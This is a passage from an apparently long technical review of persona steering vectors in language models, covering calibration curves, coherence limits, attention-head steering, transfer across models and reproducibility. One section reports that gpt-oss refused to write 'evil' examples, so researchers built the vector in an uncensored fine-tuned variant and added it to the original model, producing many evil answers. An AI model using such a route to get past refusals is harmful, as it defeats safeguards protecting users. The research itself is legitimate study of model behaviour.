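For example, suppose an activation is a single number and the network has learned the velocity $(6 - h)/2$, which moves every activation towards 6. With $T$ = 1.5, each of the three steps lasts 0.5. An activation of 2 has a velocity of 2, so the first step takes it to 3, and the next two take it to 3.75 and 4.31. An activation that starts at 5 ends at 5.58. With this invented velocity, an answer that already shows the trait therefore gets a smaller push. The real network can learn to adjust in this way, but nothing guarantees that it will.

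The second part is the measured curve, which Jin and colleagues call a dose–response curve. They run the model at 13 flow times from 0 to 3 on a set of calibration questions and average the trait scores at each one. Random variation can make the average dip where it should rise, so they fit an isotonic regression, the closest curve that never goes down. In practice, this means averaging neighbouring points that are out of order. Here is a small invented case:

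| Flow time | Measured score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 18 | 16 |
| 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 52 |
| 2 | 70 | 70 |

To serve a request, the system reads the curve backwards. For a requested score $r$ it picks the smallest flow time whose fitted score reaches $r$:

$$u^\star(r) = \inf\{u : \hat{s}(u) \ge r\}$$

A request for an intensity of 40 falls two-thirds of the way from 16 to 52, so the system chooses a flow time two-thirds of the way from 1 to 1.5, or 1.33. For a request of 16, it chooses 0.5, the start of the flat stretch. It marks requests for 80 or 2 as unreachable because they lie outside the curve's range.

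### Accuracy on new questions

Jin and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B on seven traits: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, optimism, impoliteness, humour and apathy. Each trait had ten questions for calibration and ten others for the test. Each trait also had four target scores (20, 40, 60 and 80), for a total of 28 requests per model. For each reachable request, they fixed the flow time in advance, generated ten answers to each test question, and compared the average score with the target.

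| Model | Mean error | Reachable requests (of 28) | Reachable, with coherence of 75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 22 | 19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4.7 | 14 | 13 |

The average errors cover only the reachable requests. Gemma has the lowest error, but its average leaves out half of its requests. Across the three models, the system could attempt 56 of 84 requests.

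Some requested intensities were too high to reach. Llama couldn't reach 60 or 80 for evil, and Gemma couldn't get past 20 for apathy. Other requests were below the model's usual level, which was the minimum because a flow time of zero leaves the model unchanged and the experiment included no negative strengths. All three models are optimistic by default, so each had only one reachable target for optimism. Gemma had none for hallucination, presumably because it already scored above 80 without steering. Being unable to lower a trait is a serious gap for products, because a developer may well want less of a trait than the model shows by default.

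Sycophancy on Qwen is one of the best cases:

| Requested score | Flow time | Average score on new questions | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4000 | 12.9 | 88.9 |
| 40 | 1.1116 | 37.1 | 90.0 |
| 60 | 1.4864 | 56.3 | 92.1 |
| 80 | 2.1983 | 80.5 | 92.9 |

Each extra 0.1 of flow time added about 3.4 points between the first two settings and about 5.1 between the second and third, so the curve isn't straight. A developer who assumed that doubling the strength doubles the sycophancy would miss most targets, which is why calibration is useful in practice.

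For every trait with more than one reachable target, on all three models, a higher request produced a higher average, so the system ranks intensities dependably. The amounts are less dependable, and some missed the request by much more than the mean error of about 6. When Jin and colleagues asked Qwen for 80 on hallucination, they got 61.3, and when they asked Llama for 20, they got 38.3. Relative errors are largest for low requests. On Llama, requests for 20 on sycophancy, humour, impoliteness and apathy gave averages between 9 and 11, about half the requested intensity. Across the three models, the 15 reachable requests for 20 gave averages from 7.5 to 38.3. Slight humour is therefore harder to get than strong humour, although most products probably need mild doses.

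The same judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, produced both the calibration scores and the test scores, so the system could hit its targets on that judge's scale without matching a human's idea of 40 or 60. Three newer judges, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, rescored answers to 17 of the Llama requests. All three rated PersonaDose's answers 12 to 16 points more coherent than those from plain vector addition, but the difference in how closely the two methods hit their targets was not significant for any of the three judges.

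Jin and colleagues didn't compare the system with prompts that ask for a little or a lot of a trait. Researchers could calibrate a range of such prompts the same way, by measuring the average score for each and picking the one closest to the requested intensity. This would be the most informative comparison to add, because the controller learned from answers that the models wrote under persona prompts.

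### Single answers

The targets are averages, so a single answer can miss them by a wide margin. The paper gives scores for some single answers, and four sets appear below. The two sycophancy rows and the hallucination row come from controllers that had extra training.

| Trait and question | Request 20 | Request 40 | Request 60 | Request 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Qwen: does modern architecture lack charm? | 0.0 | 26.6 | 78.4 | 84.0 |
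| Sycophancy, Llama: have smartphones made us worse at boredom? | 14.6 | 83.4 | 85.9 | 84.3 |
| Hallucination, Llama: how did Leonardo paint a work that never existed? | 0.7 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 99.8 |
| Humour, Gemma: how does encryption work? | 19.2 | 83.8 | 69.4 | 88.3 |

Answers requested at an intensity of 40 scored anywhere from 0 to 83.8. In the encryption example, the answer requested at 40 scored as funnier than the one requested at 60. Jin and colleagues picked these examples because they read well, so the examples can't be used to estimate how much a typical answer differs from the requested intensity. The paper gives uncertainty ranges for the averages but not for single answers.

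Some traits may have few intermediate levels. For example, the model either treats the Leonardo painting as real or it doesn't. At requested intensities of 20 and 40, it correctly called the painting fictional, but at 80 it described an oil and tempera work of about 4 feet by 3 feet. An average hallucination score of 40 could therefore come largely from a mixture of honest answers and complete inventions.

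### Setting a coherence floor

Strong steering can raise a trait score while making the text incoherent, so Jin and colleagues compare the highest trait score each method reaches with average coherence at 75 or above. For evil, sycophancy and hallucination together, plain vector addition reached 41.9 on Llama, 64.0 on Qwen and 68.2 on Gemma. PersonaDose reached 75.1, 82.3 and 86.0 on the same models.

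Much of the gain comes from traits that a plain vector can barely produce in readable text. On Qwen, the score for evil rose from 3.3 with the plain vector to 71.5 with the trained controller. The controller often added nothing where the plain vector already worked. The plain vector scored higher in 7 of the 21 combinations of model and trait, including humour on Qwen, where it scored 69.8 against the controller's 62.2. A developer who wants a common, harmless trait might do as well with the plain vector.

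Settings that met the coherence floor during calibration did not reliably meet it on new questions. For each trait, Jin and colleagues chose the strength with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 75 or above on the calibration questions, then tried it on the test questions. The gain in trait expression carried over almost unchanged, but coherence stayed at 75 or above for only one of the three traits on Llama and two on Qwen, compared with all three on Gemma. One would expect this from choosing the strongest setting that just passes, since even a small drop in coherence on new questions then puts it below the floor. A developer could leave a margin, for example by calibrating to 80 to keep coherence at 75 or above.

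In the test of intermediate requests, all the failures occurred at the stronger intensities. Llama fell below 75 when asked for 80 on humour, 80 on impoliteness or 60 on apathy, and Gemma did so when asked for 80 on humour.

*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) instead compares methods at one fixed level of coherence. For each method, the procedure searches strengths between 0 and 10, starting at 5. If the answers are more coherent than the target, it continues in the upper half of the range, and otherwise in the lower half, halving the range again after each test. It then estimates the method's trait score at exactly the target coherence. This prevents a method from looking better just because its answers are less coherent, but the search assumes that coherence falls steadily as strength rises.

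Both procedures use average coherence, so a method with 75 perfect answers and 25 of pure gibberish would still pass a floor of 75.

### Recalibrating after an update

Jin and colleagues also trained the Qwen controller further, without changing the underlying model, and measured its curve again. At the strongest settings that passed the coherence floor on calibration questions, the average score for evil, sycophancy and hallucination rose from 78.7 to 93.7. The flow time for a sycophancy score of 60 fell from 1.4864 to 0.8745.

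The experiment didn't test keeping the old setting, but its other results give a good idea of what would happen. The updated controller scored 80.6 for sycophancy at a flow time of 1.18 and 95.6 at 2. At the old setting of 1.4864, a request for 60 would probably have produced a score between those two, and users would have noticed a much more flattering assistant.

Remeasuring the curves took only 1,170 answers for three traits. With the new curves, 11 of 12 requests were reachable, the mean error was 6.2, and average coherence was above 75 for each of the 11. The same update on Llama also raised trait scores, from 57.2 to 75.1, but average coherence fell from 79.2 to 74.1.

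Calibration also works for an ordinary steering vector. On Qwen, Jin and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to plain vector addition. The calibrated vector could reach 9 of the 12 requested intensities, 8 of them with coherence of at least 75, with a mean error of 8.2. PersonaDose's error was measured on a different set of requests, so comparing the two errors doesn't show that PersonaDose is more accurate. A developer could therefore adopt the calibration step without training a controller, although PersonaDose covers more of the scale in readable text.

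### One direction, four behaviours

Calibration assumes that a higher strength gives more of the same trait. That is one half of the linear representation hypothesis, and there are now direct counterexamples to both halves. In a note from November, *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, John Hewitt (2026) trained a single steering vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and towards that task alone. One of the four tasks is to write with negative sentiment.

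In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer well for their own task, but whose sum steers for an unrelated third task. If such vectors were common, a developer who added a warmth vector to a humour vector could get neither trait.

It may seem odd that the same direction can do different things at different strengths, but the later layers of a model are full of units that respond only above some threshold. Suppose a push of size $x$ drives two behaviours:

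$$A = \max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x-2), \qquad B = \max(0, x-2)$$

When $x$ increases from 2 to 3, $A$ changes from 1 to 0 and $B$ changes from 0 to 1. Two thresholds are enough to replace one behaviour with another as the push grows, and a real model has many thousands of them.

One objection is that Hewitt's vectors might be directions the model never uses. He found them by gradient descent, which can produce such a direction because it has thousands of numbers to adjust until the vector does what he wanted. A persona vector, by contrast, comes from averaging activations that the model produced.

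Hewitt anticipates this and disagrees. He sees no reason to call an average of activations natural, since averages in high-dimensional spaces are odd objects too. He adds that vectors from gradient descent steer better and damage the text less. He thinks anyone who believes the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition rules out his counterexamples. He grants that such a definition may exist and that some directions may be truly linear.

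Hewitt is right that nobody can assume linearity in advance. His experiments show that such vectors exist, but not how often a developer who averages activations would end up with one. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary persona vectors behave better, because a calibrated plain vector covered three-quarters of the requested range with moderate errors. A developer is safest trusting a vector only at strengths where someone has measured it, and measuring more than the intended trait. A calibration curve that records only sycophancy wouldn't reveal that the model had also turned gloomy. Hewitt similarly advises expecting the model to process any intervention in complicated ways and putting the effort into strong evaluations.

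### Why strong steering garbles the text

Part of the damage probably comes from overlap between directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) illustrates this with three independent concepts in two dimensions. They can't all be perpendicular, so steering one affects the others. At best, the three lines are 60 degrees apart, and a push along one shifts the position along each of the others by half as much. If a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, every vector will have side effects of this kind, and they will grow with the steering strength.

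*Steering at the Source* (Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) attributes the problem to the residual stream. By the middle layers, the stream holds everything the earlier layers have written, including facts, places and dates. A difference of means taken there will pick up some of this unrelated material, which the paper calls off-target noise, and steering at high strength amplifies the noise along with the trait.

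They show what the collapse looks like by steering Qwen2.5-7B towards humour when the system prompt already asks for it. The question is how to recycle household items:

| Steering strength | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

The prompt alone gave a funny and mostly readable answer, with jokes about old bottles becoming park benches. Steering at a strength of 1 raised humour by about 3 points and lowered coherence by 33 points. At 2.5, the answer was little more than the word "like" repeated, but it still scored 55.9 for humour. Calibrating on trait scores alone would have meant counting it as moderately funny.

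Standard benchmarks detected little of this collapse. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scores stayed within 0.5% for every persona except hallucination, even at strengths where the written answers had become incoherent. This is probably because MMLU needs only one letter per question, whereas in a long answer each garbled word becomes part of the input for the next. Perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, did not reliably track the collapse either. Scores on an instruction-following test fell, but only modestly and after coherence had dropped. Izawa and colleagues found that pushing a model towards an extreme persona made the text incoherent sooner than pushing it back towards neutral.

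### Steering only three attention heads

As a remedy, Izawa and colleagues propose steering where the persona first appears. They computed persona vectors before and after every component and found that the direction changed sharply at one attention layer, the 20th in Qwen2.5-7B and the 14th in Llama-3.1-8B. Each attention layer contains a few dozen heads, small units that work in parallel and add their results together. The researchers scored each head in the layer they had found by how much it contributed to the layer's persona vector. The same three heads stood out in each model, and the researchers named them Style Modulation Heads. The exception was hallucination on Qwen, for which they steered three other heads in the 19th layer.

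When Qwen was given the persona in a system prompt, switching off the high-scoring heads in a few layers sharply reduced the trait scores but not coherence or MMLU scores. Switching off random heads had no such effect. So a prompted persona seems to depend on some of the same components that steering acts on.

The main test compared five places to steer, on six personas, both for adding a trait and for removing one. The score is the average trait level a method can reach while coherence stays at 80 or above. Steering the three heads did best in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. For adding humour on Qwen, it scored 60.7, while the usual method, steering the residual stream at the end of the layer, scored 17.8. On Llama, it did not do best at increasing evil, sycophancy or hallucination. For increasing hallucination, it scored 38.5, while steering the residual stream just after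 the attention layer scored 56.3.

These results support the idea that off-target noise causes much of the damage, but the paper's framing of "where to steer" is a little misleading. In these two models, the output of an attention layer is a weighted sum of its heads' outputs $o_i$:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_i o_i W_i$$

The model adds this sum to the residual stream, so adding $\alpha f_i$ to the output of each of the three heads adds the same vector, $\alpha \sum f_i W_i$, to the stream at every token. This is ordinary residual-stream steering with a vector built from three heads instead of from everything in the stream. The improvement over steering the stream at that same point must therefore come from a cleaner vector. Developers could compute this vector once and use it with existing steering software.

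The remedy has costs and limits:

- When Izawa and colleagues amplified harmful traits, steering the heads sometimes lowered MMLU and instruction-following scores more than steering the residual stream did.
- The heads needed strengths of up to 14, compared with 10 elsewhere, so a developer who switches to them has to calibrate again.
- In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, the important heads were spread over several layers. On Qwen3-30B, the best layer also differed between traits.

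Izawa and colleagues suspect that larger models have room to spread each function more widely. They didn't repeat the full comparison of steering locations on these two models, but coherence on Gemma-3-12B stayed high even at the strongest trait scores. Both models are small compared with the leading commercial models, and nobody has shown that steering a handful of heads would be enough in those.

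## Repeating a persona in other models and versions

The layers, heads and strengths used in the experiments above are specific to particular models. A developer with a working persona may want to reproduce it with the same setup, reuse the vector on the model's next version, or apply the same method to another company's model. Steering can do well on one of these tasks and badly on another.

### Running the same setup again

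Adding a fixed vector introduces no randomness. If the model also picks its most probable token at every step (greedy decoding), the same prompt should give the same answer each time. *Persona Non Grata* (2026), which measures how often models with assigned personas comply with harmful requests, found almost no variation between random seeds under steering. The paper presents this as an advantage of steering over other methods, but prompting with greedy decoding would be just as repeatable.

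Products usually sample tokens at random, so a model's answer to the same question can vary. In Zeng and colleagues' data, with about 200 answers per setting, the standard deviation of the trait scores averaged 12 points without steering and 17 at the highest strength. An average over 200 answers should therefore repeat to within about 3 points, but two answers to the same question can differ by much more.

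Rebuilding the vector from the trait description can also introduce variation, because a different model may write the contrasting prompts. In *PERSONA*, vectors for Llama-3-8B averaged 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the prompts and 8.93 when the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B did. The drop is modest, but a developer can avoid it by saving the vector as well as the trait description.

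### Fifty-three traits in two models

Zeng and colleagues ran one recipe on two open models from different companies, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Their 53 traits cover four domains: clinicians, elementary teaching, work as an AI agent, and a generic group that includes humour and sycophancy. They compared each trait's score without steering to its score at a strength of 2.5, averaged over the layers they tested, and gave it one of three labels:

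- **Natural:** the model scores at least 70 without steering, and steering adds no more than 10 points.
- **Steerable:** the model scores below 70, and steering adds at least 10 points.
- **Intractable:** the model scores below 70 and steering adds little, or the recipe yields no usable examples.

| Domain | Traits | Qwen3-8B: steerable / natural / intractable | gpt-oss-20b: steerable / natural / intractable |
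|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 17 | 10 / 6 / 1 | 10 / 6 / 1 |
| Generic | 19 | 16 / 3 / 0 | 7 / 7 / 4, plus "evil" |
| Elementary teaching | 8 | 2 / 6 / 0 | 1 / 7 / 0 |
| Agentic | 9 | 0 / 9 / 0 | 0 / 9 / 0 |

The two models' results match closely outside the generic domain. Both models are empathetic and resourceful by default, and the same six clinician traits are natural in both. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results judged all six desirable. The ten clinician traits the psychologist judged undesirable, such as premature reassurance, are all steerable rather than natural.

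A developer who switched models would notice the difference in generic traits. Sixteen of the 19 are steerable in Qwen, but only seven in gpt-oss. Hyperbole rose sharply in both, by 42 points in Qwen and 46 in gpt-oss. But adding the humour vector to gpt-oss lowered its humour score by 27 points on average. The best layer also differed, and was most often the 20th in Qwen and the 15th in gpt-oss.

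The "natural" label partly reflects a ceiling effect, since a trait that already scores 95 can gain at most 5 points. Zeng and colleagues didn't systematically test negative strengths, so their results don't show whether a developer can weaken a natural trait. The labels are also coarse. Moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changes up to ten labels per model, and averaging over layers can hide a trait that steers well at only one layer. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, also graded its own answers. Because the two models differ in size, maker and training, it is unclear which difference causes the gap between them.

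A persona usually combines several traits, so Zeng and colleagues also steered Qwen with all 171 pairs of generic traits, each at full strength. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and both weakened in 40. All 40 pairs that weakened combined two steerable traits. Since gpt-oss has more natural traits and fewer steerable ones, a combination that fails in Qwen might work in gpt-oss, but they didn't test the pairs there.

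The most useful result for developers who have to repeat the work with every new model may be a shortcut that needs about a thirtieth as many generated answers as the full sweep. The shortcut is to score 20 to 40 unsteered answers per trait and note whether the model refuses to write examples. This predicted the full label for 92.5% of traits in Qwen and 88.5% in gpt-oss.

The "evil" trait needed a different method because gpt-oss refused to write the examples. Zeng and colleagues built the vector in AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public fine-tuned variant that does write them, and added it to the original model. At layer 14 and a strength of 2.5, the original model's answers averaged 61.6 out of 100 for evil, with a standard deviation of 44.4. A spread that wide means most answers were either very evil or harmless. In some of the harmless answers, the model's written reasoning began to turn harmful and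 then switched back to a refusal.

### Wider comparisons between models

Other comparisons find differences of similar size. In *Steer Like the LLM*, the difference-of-means method reached an average trait score of 46.1 on Llama-3.2-3B, 49.8 on Llama-3.1-8B and 74.8 on Qwen2.5-7B, all at a coherence of 80. The best of the paper's trained methods scored 91.8, 99.1 and 87.2 on the same models, so much of the gap between models seems to come from the simpler method rather than from an inability to steer some of them.

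*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Across 18 models, it compares vectors from three extraction methods with vectors trained for the same behaviour. The extracted vectors nearly matched the trained ones at producing bullet points (0.88 against 0.89), but they did no better than no steering at making the model speak like a pirate or a grumpy critic.

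*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) is the widest survey, covering three older methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement. One method, DoLa, which favours factual answers by comparing the predictions of early and late layers, raised accuracy on a truthfulness test from 0.26 to 0.32 on the original Llama but lowered it from 0.44 to 0.39 on Qwen 2 72B. None of the three methods uses persona vectors, so the failure rates don't carry over to them. The survey is better evidence that a method's success on one or two models predicts little about how well it will work on another.

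### Persona vectors during pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues studied what happens to a vector as training continues. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They took 17 snapshots, covering 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens of training, and built vectors for four personas: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

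A model at this stage hasn't learned to follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex, either cruel or kind, and had the model continue a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet". They kept the layer and strength fixed for each persona. The evil, sycophantic and impolite personas used layer 16 and a steering vector half as long as the average activation, while the humorous persona used layer 20 and a vector 0.3 times as long as the average activation.

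Usable vectors appeared after about 0.22% of pretraining (13 billion tokens). They may exist earlier, but the first snapshots couldn't generate coherent examples to build them from. The evil vector was close to full strength by then, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining. Random vectors and vectors built from shuffled labels had little effect, and real vectors of the same length had 3 to 10 times more effect.

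Vectors from early snapshots also steered the finished model, including the versions trained to be assistants. This is surprising because the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of about 73 degrees).

Training on example conversations weakened the effect of the impolite vector, and later training on preferences between answers weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic ones. The researchers also chose new steering strengths for the assistant versions. On Apertus-8B, a second open model, they raised the strength for impoliteness from 0.15 to 0.7 and lowered the strength for evil from 0.5 to 0.3. Apertus was also an exception, because evil vectors from before it had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its assistant version.

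When a developer updates a model by training it further, the old vector is a good starting point, but the developer has to measure its strength again, as with the retrained controller in *Persona Dosing*. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found something similar for vectors trained to improve mathematics. When the researchers swapped these vectors between base, assistant and maths versions of a model, the vectors usually kept part of their benefit.

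A steering vector may not work the same way in a new version that the company trains from scratch. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that small models trained from different random seeds have activation spaces that are rotated relative to each other, so the same vector $v$ can even have the opposite effect in another model. To correct for this, the paper proposes running the same texts through both models, fitting the rotation $R$ that best lines up their activations, and adding $Rv$ instead of $v$. The paper extends its conclusion to all independently trained large models, but the model it tested has only 70 million parameters.

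Models with different architectures may have activations of different sizes, so *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026) learns a translation between them. For most traits, building a new vector would be easier, since it takes only about a hundred answers of each kind. Translation makes more sense when the new model refuses to write those answers.

### Different vectors with the same effect

One possible reason a vector 73 degrees away from the final one still works is that many different vectors have nearly the same effect on a model's output. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that behaviour alone can never single out one vector as the right one.

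Their proof uses an approximation for small pushes:

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) \approx \text{logits}(0) + \alpha J v$$

The Jacobian matrix $J$ gives the change in each logit for a small change in each number of the activation. If $Jv_0 = 0$ for some vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ produce the same logits. All such vectors $v_0$ make up the null space of $J$. Any multiple of $v_0$ is also in the null space, so infinitely many vectors are equivalent to $v$.

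Suppose an activation has two numbers, and their sum sets the model's preference for a joke over a plain sentence. Adding either (3, 1) or (−1, 5) raises that preference by 4, although the two vectors are almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.12. Their difference, (−4, 4), has no effect because its two numbers cancel.

The proof assumes that the later layers respond smoothly, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. It also assumes that $J$ has a null space and that this null space is the same for every prompt. The last assumption is weak because $J$ changes with the prompt, so a vector in the null space for one prompt may not be in it for another.

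Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea with five traits on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 changed the trait scores by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two extraction methods also gave similar scores, even where their cosine similarity was −0.54. But the tables of trait scores compare steered answers only with other steered answers, so a small difference could also mean that neither vector had much effect.

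Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparison of raw logits is less favourable to the theory. They added a perpendicular vector as long as $v$. If it lay in the null space, the logits wouldn't move, but on Qwen they moved 85–105% as far as they did under steering. Venkatesh and Kurapath stress that replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further still, and that the perpendicular vector's shift was only about 0.7 times as large. Geometry alone predicts this ratio. Adding a perpendicular vector of length $\lVert v\rVert$ moves the activation by $\lVert v\rVert$, while swapping $v$ for a random vector of the same length moves it by about $\sqrt{2}\,\lVert v\rVert$, and $1/\sqrt{2}$ is about 0.71.

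So the experiments don't establish a large null space. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide better support for the weaker claim that quite different vectors can produce similar trait scores. They built evil vectors from character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The vectors had cosines below 0.5 with one another, but all of them made OLMo-3 more evil. The kind of evil differed somewhat, with the dialogue vector producing more harm justified by ideals and very little sadism.

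Venkatesh and Kurapath say their argument does not mean that steering fails. A saved vector keeps working in an unchanged model whether or not it is unique. Their argument is a reason to compare vectors by their effects rather than by the angle between them, and not to assume that a successful vector is the model's only representation of a trait. It also suggests why two vectors that work equally well now might not after an update. If the new version of the toy model gives the second number half as much weight, (3, 1) raises the preference for a joke by 3.5 and (−1, 5) raises it by 1.5.

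### What to record

A developer who wants the homework assistant's humour to be repeatable could save the vector together with a record like this one, whose entries are invented:

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model revision | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the identifier of the exact files |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit weights |
| Chat template | The model's own, with the full system prompt |
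| Layer | Output of layer 16, counting from 1 |
| Token positions | Averaged over answer tokens, added at answer tokens |
| Vector scaling | Length 1, then multiplied by the average activation length |
| Strength | 0.3 |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, at most 500 tokens, fixed seed |
| Judge | Exact model version and full rubric |

The OLMo-3 results are the main reason to record the model revision. The layer is also worth recording because the best one differs between Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Izawa and colleagues found that persona vectors and activations for ordinary text change sharply at different layers, so a developer can't easily use those activations to find the right layer.

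**Numerical precision** has a fairly small effect on steering. Companies often save memory by storing weights with 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16, which is called quantization. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, built vectors separately at each precision on four models. The 8-bit vectors had cosine similarities of at least 0.989 with the 16-bit ones, and the 4-bit vectors at least 0.945. The quantized models needed between 0.74 and 1.12 times the 16-bit steering strength to produce the same change in sentiment. *One Vector or Many?* (2026) also found that steering still worked under both kinds of quantization, although 4-bit weights moved the average activations by 7–11%. Quantization can reduce a model's general performance more than it weakens steering. Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 54.5% to 36.5% at 4 bits before any steering.

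The evidence on **chat templates**, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, is mostly indirect. The template determines which token sits at a given position. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that reading activations at a fixed position often picked up padding or the end-of-text marker, so the position had to be set for each model.

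Papers also differ in the **token positions** they use to compute the vector. Moskvoretskii and colleagues average over the whole answer, while *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses the end of the prompt. Where the vector is added can matter even more. When Bhandari and Wade steered only the last token, MMLU accuracy stayed flat at every strength, but when they steered every token, it fell from 80% to 36%.

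**Scaling and strength** belong together in the record. Bhandari and Wade scaled all their vectors to length 1 and used them to make the models' reasoning longer. The third column of this table gives the highest strength at which almost all answers still ended normally:

| Model | Average activation length | Highest usable strength | Strength as a share of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |
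| Mistral-7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 267.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 403.3 | 200 | 0.50 |

The raw strengths differ by a factor of 50. Dividing them by the activation length reduces the factor to about 6, so scaling makes a first guess much better but doesn't replace calibration.

Sampling settings affect whether anyone can regenerate the same answers. Zeng and colleagues set no global random seed, so they treat their saved answers as the main record. Software versions matter too. Da Silva and colleagues left out some Gemma 2 and OLMo experiments because a standard library had changed how it handled tokens and stored activations.

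The conclusion can depend on the **judge** even when the steering stays the same. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) found that its automatic judge agreed too poorly with three human raters to be trusted (F1 score of 0.562, where 1 is perfect). Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their comparison of evil vectors, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with DeepSeek-V4-Flash for both choosing the examples and scoring. The new vectors pointed almost the same way as the old ones, with cosines of at least 0.92. But the dialogue vector went from the weakest on average to the strongest, and its effect on dialogue questions rose from about 19 points to 46.

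## Steering and prompting compared on Big Five personality traits

Researchers who steer personas often choose their own traits and write their own rubrics, which makes their results hard to compare. Psychology offers a standard set of traits, the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists derived these with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which descriptions of people tend to go together. They measure each trait with a questionnaire in which people rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They reverse the scores for statements that indicate the opposite, such as "I don't talk a lot". Language models can take the same questionnaires, though a model's answers may not match its behavior. The Big Five also suit tests of steering in both directions, because both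 ends of each trait are meaningful.

### Detection and control in Llama 3.3 70B

Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, looked for Big Five directions in Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model than most steering researchers use. They had the model answer a 50-item questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and briefly explain every answer. The ratings gave each character five trait scores, and the explanations served as a description of the character. They then put each description in the system prompt, asked the model ten general questions and recorded the activations at every layer.

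Most persona vectors come from comparing two groups of answers. Frising and Balcells also used the scores in between. For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score and fitted a linear regression:

$$s = w \cdot a + b$$

Here $a$ is the average activation, $s$ is the trait score, and $b$ is a constant. The weights $w$ serve both as a detector of the trait and as a steering vector.

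The researchers tested $w$ as a detector on adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of each trait. It separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle to late layers. A good fit to the characters' scores would be weaker evidence because, as with Braun's linear classifiers, each activation has far more numbers (8,192) than there were different scores to fit (at most 41 per trait).

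Control was less dependable. In the main test, the model was given five extraverted and five introverted statements and had to pick the five that suited it best. As the steering strength rose, its choices moved in jumps from introverted to extraverted. This worked reliably only when the steering vector came from activations averaged over the whole prompt. The vector from the answer tokens was less reliable, and the one from the last prompt token failed. The text turned into gibberish at strengths below −0.4 or above 0.4.

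Frising and Balcells then added a description of an extraverted character to the system prompt. Steering now had no visible effect at any strength, and the model kept choosing as an extravert would. The failure to make the character more introverted is the more informative result, because steering towards extraversion had little room to change the model's choices. They conclude that explicit instructions take precedence over steering vectors, although they tested this with only one trait and one kind of question.

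They also tried open-ended requests, such as naming the primary colours or dealing with an unhappy customer, and saw little change in the answers. But they judged the answers by reading them, not by scoring them, and they acknowledge that the effect may have been too subtle to notice.

### Stronger results in smaller models

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, moving Big Five traits in both directions on five open models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. They built their vectors from differences of means and steered at two layers at once. They chose one layer in advance for each trait, using tests to find where a small push had the largest effect on the next token. The other was the layer that responded most to the current prompt. The fixed layer received 80% of the push. They used the highest strength that kept average fluency at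 or above 3.5 out of 5.

These are the questionnaire scores for Llama-3-8B, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Trait | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.8 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Extraversion | 1.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Agreeableness | 1.3 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Neuroticism | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

The average gap between the two steered columns is 2.64 points, compared with about 2.1 on questions about everyday situations. The drop in agreeableness from 4.2 to 1.3 is especially useful because the *Persona Dosing* experiment couldn't lower a trait below its default level.

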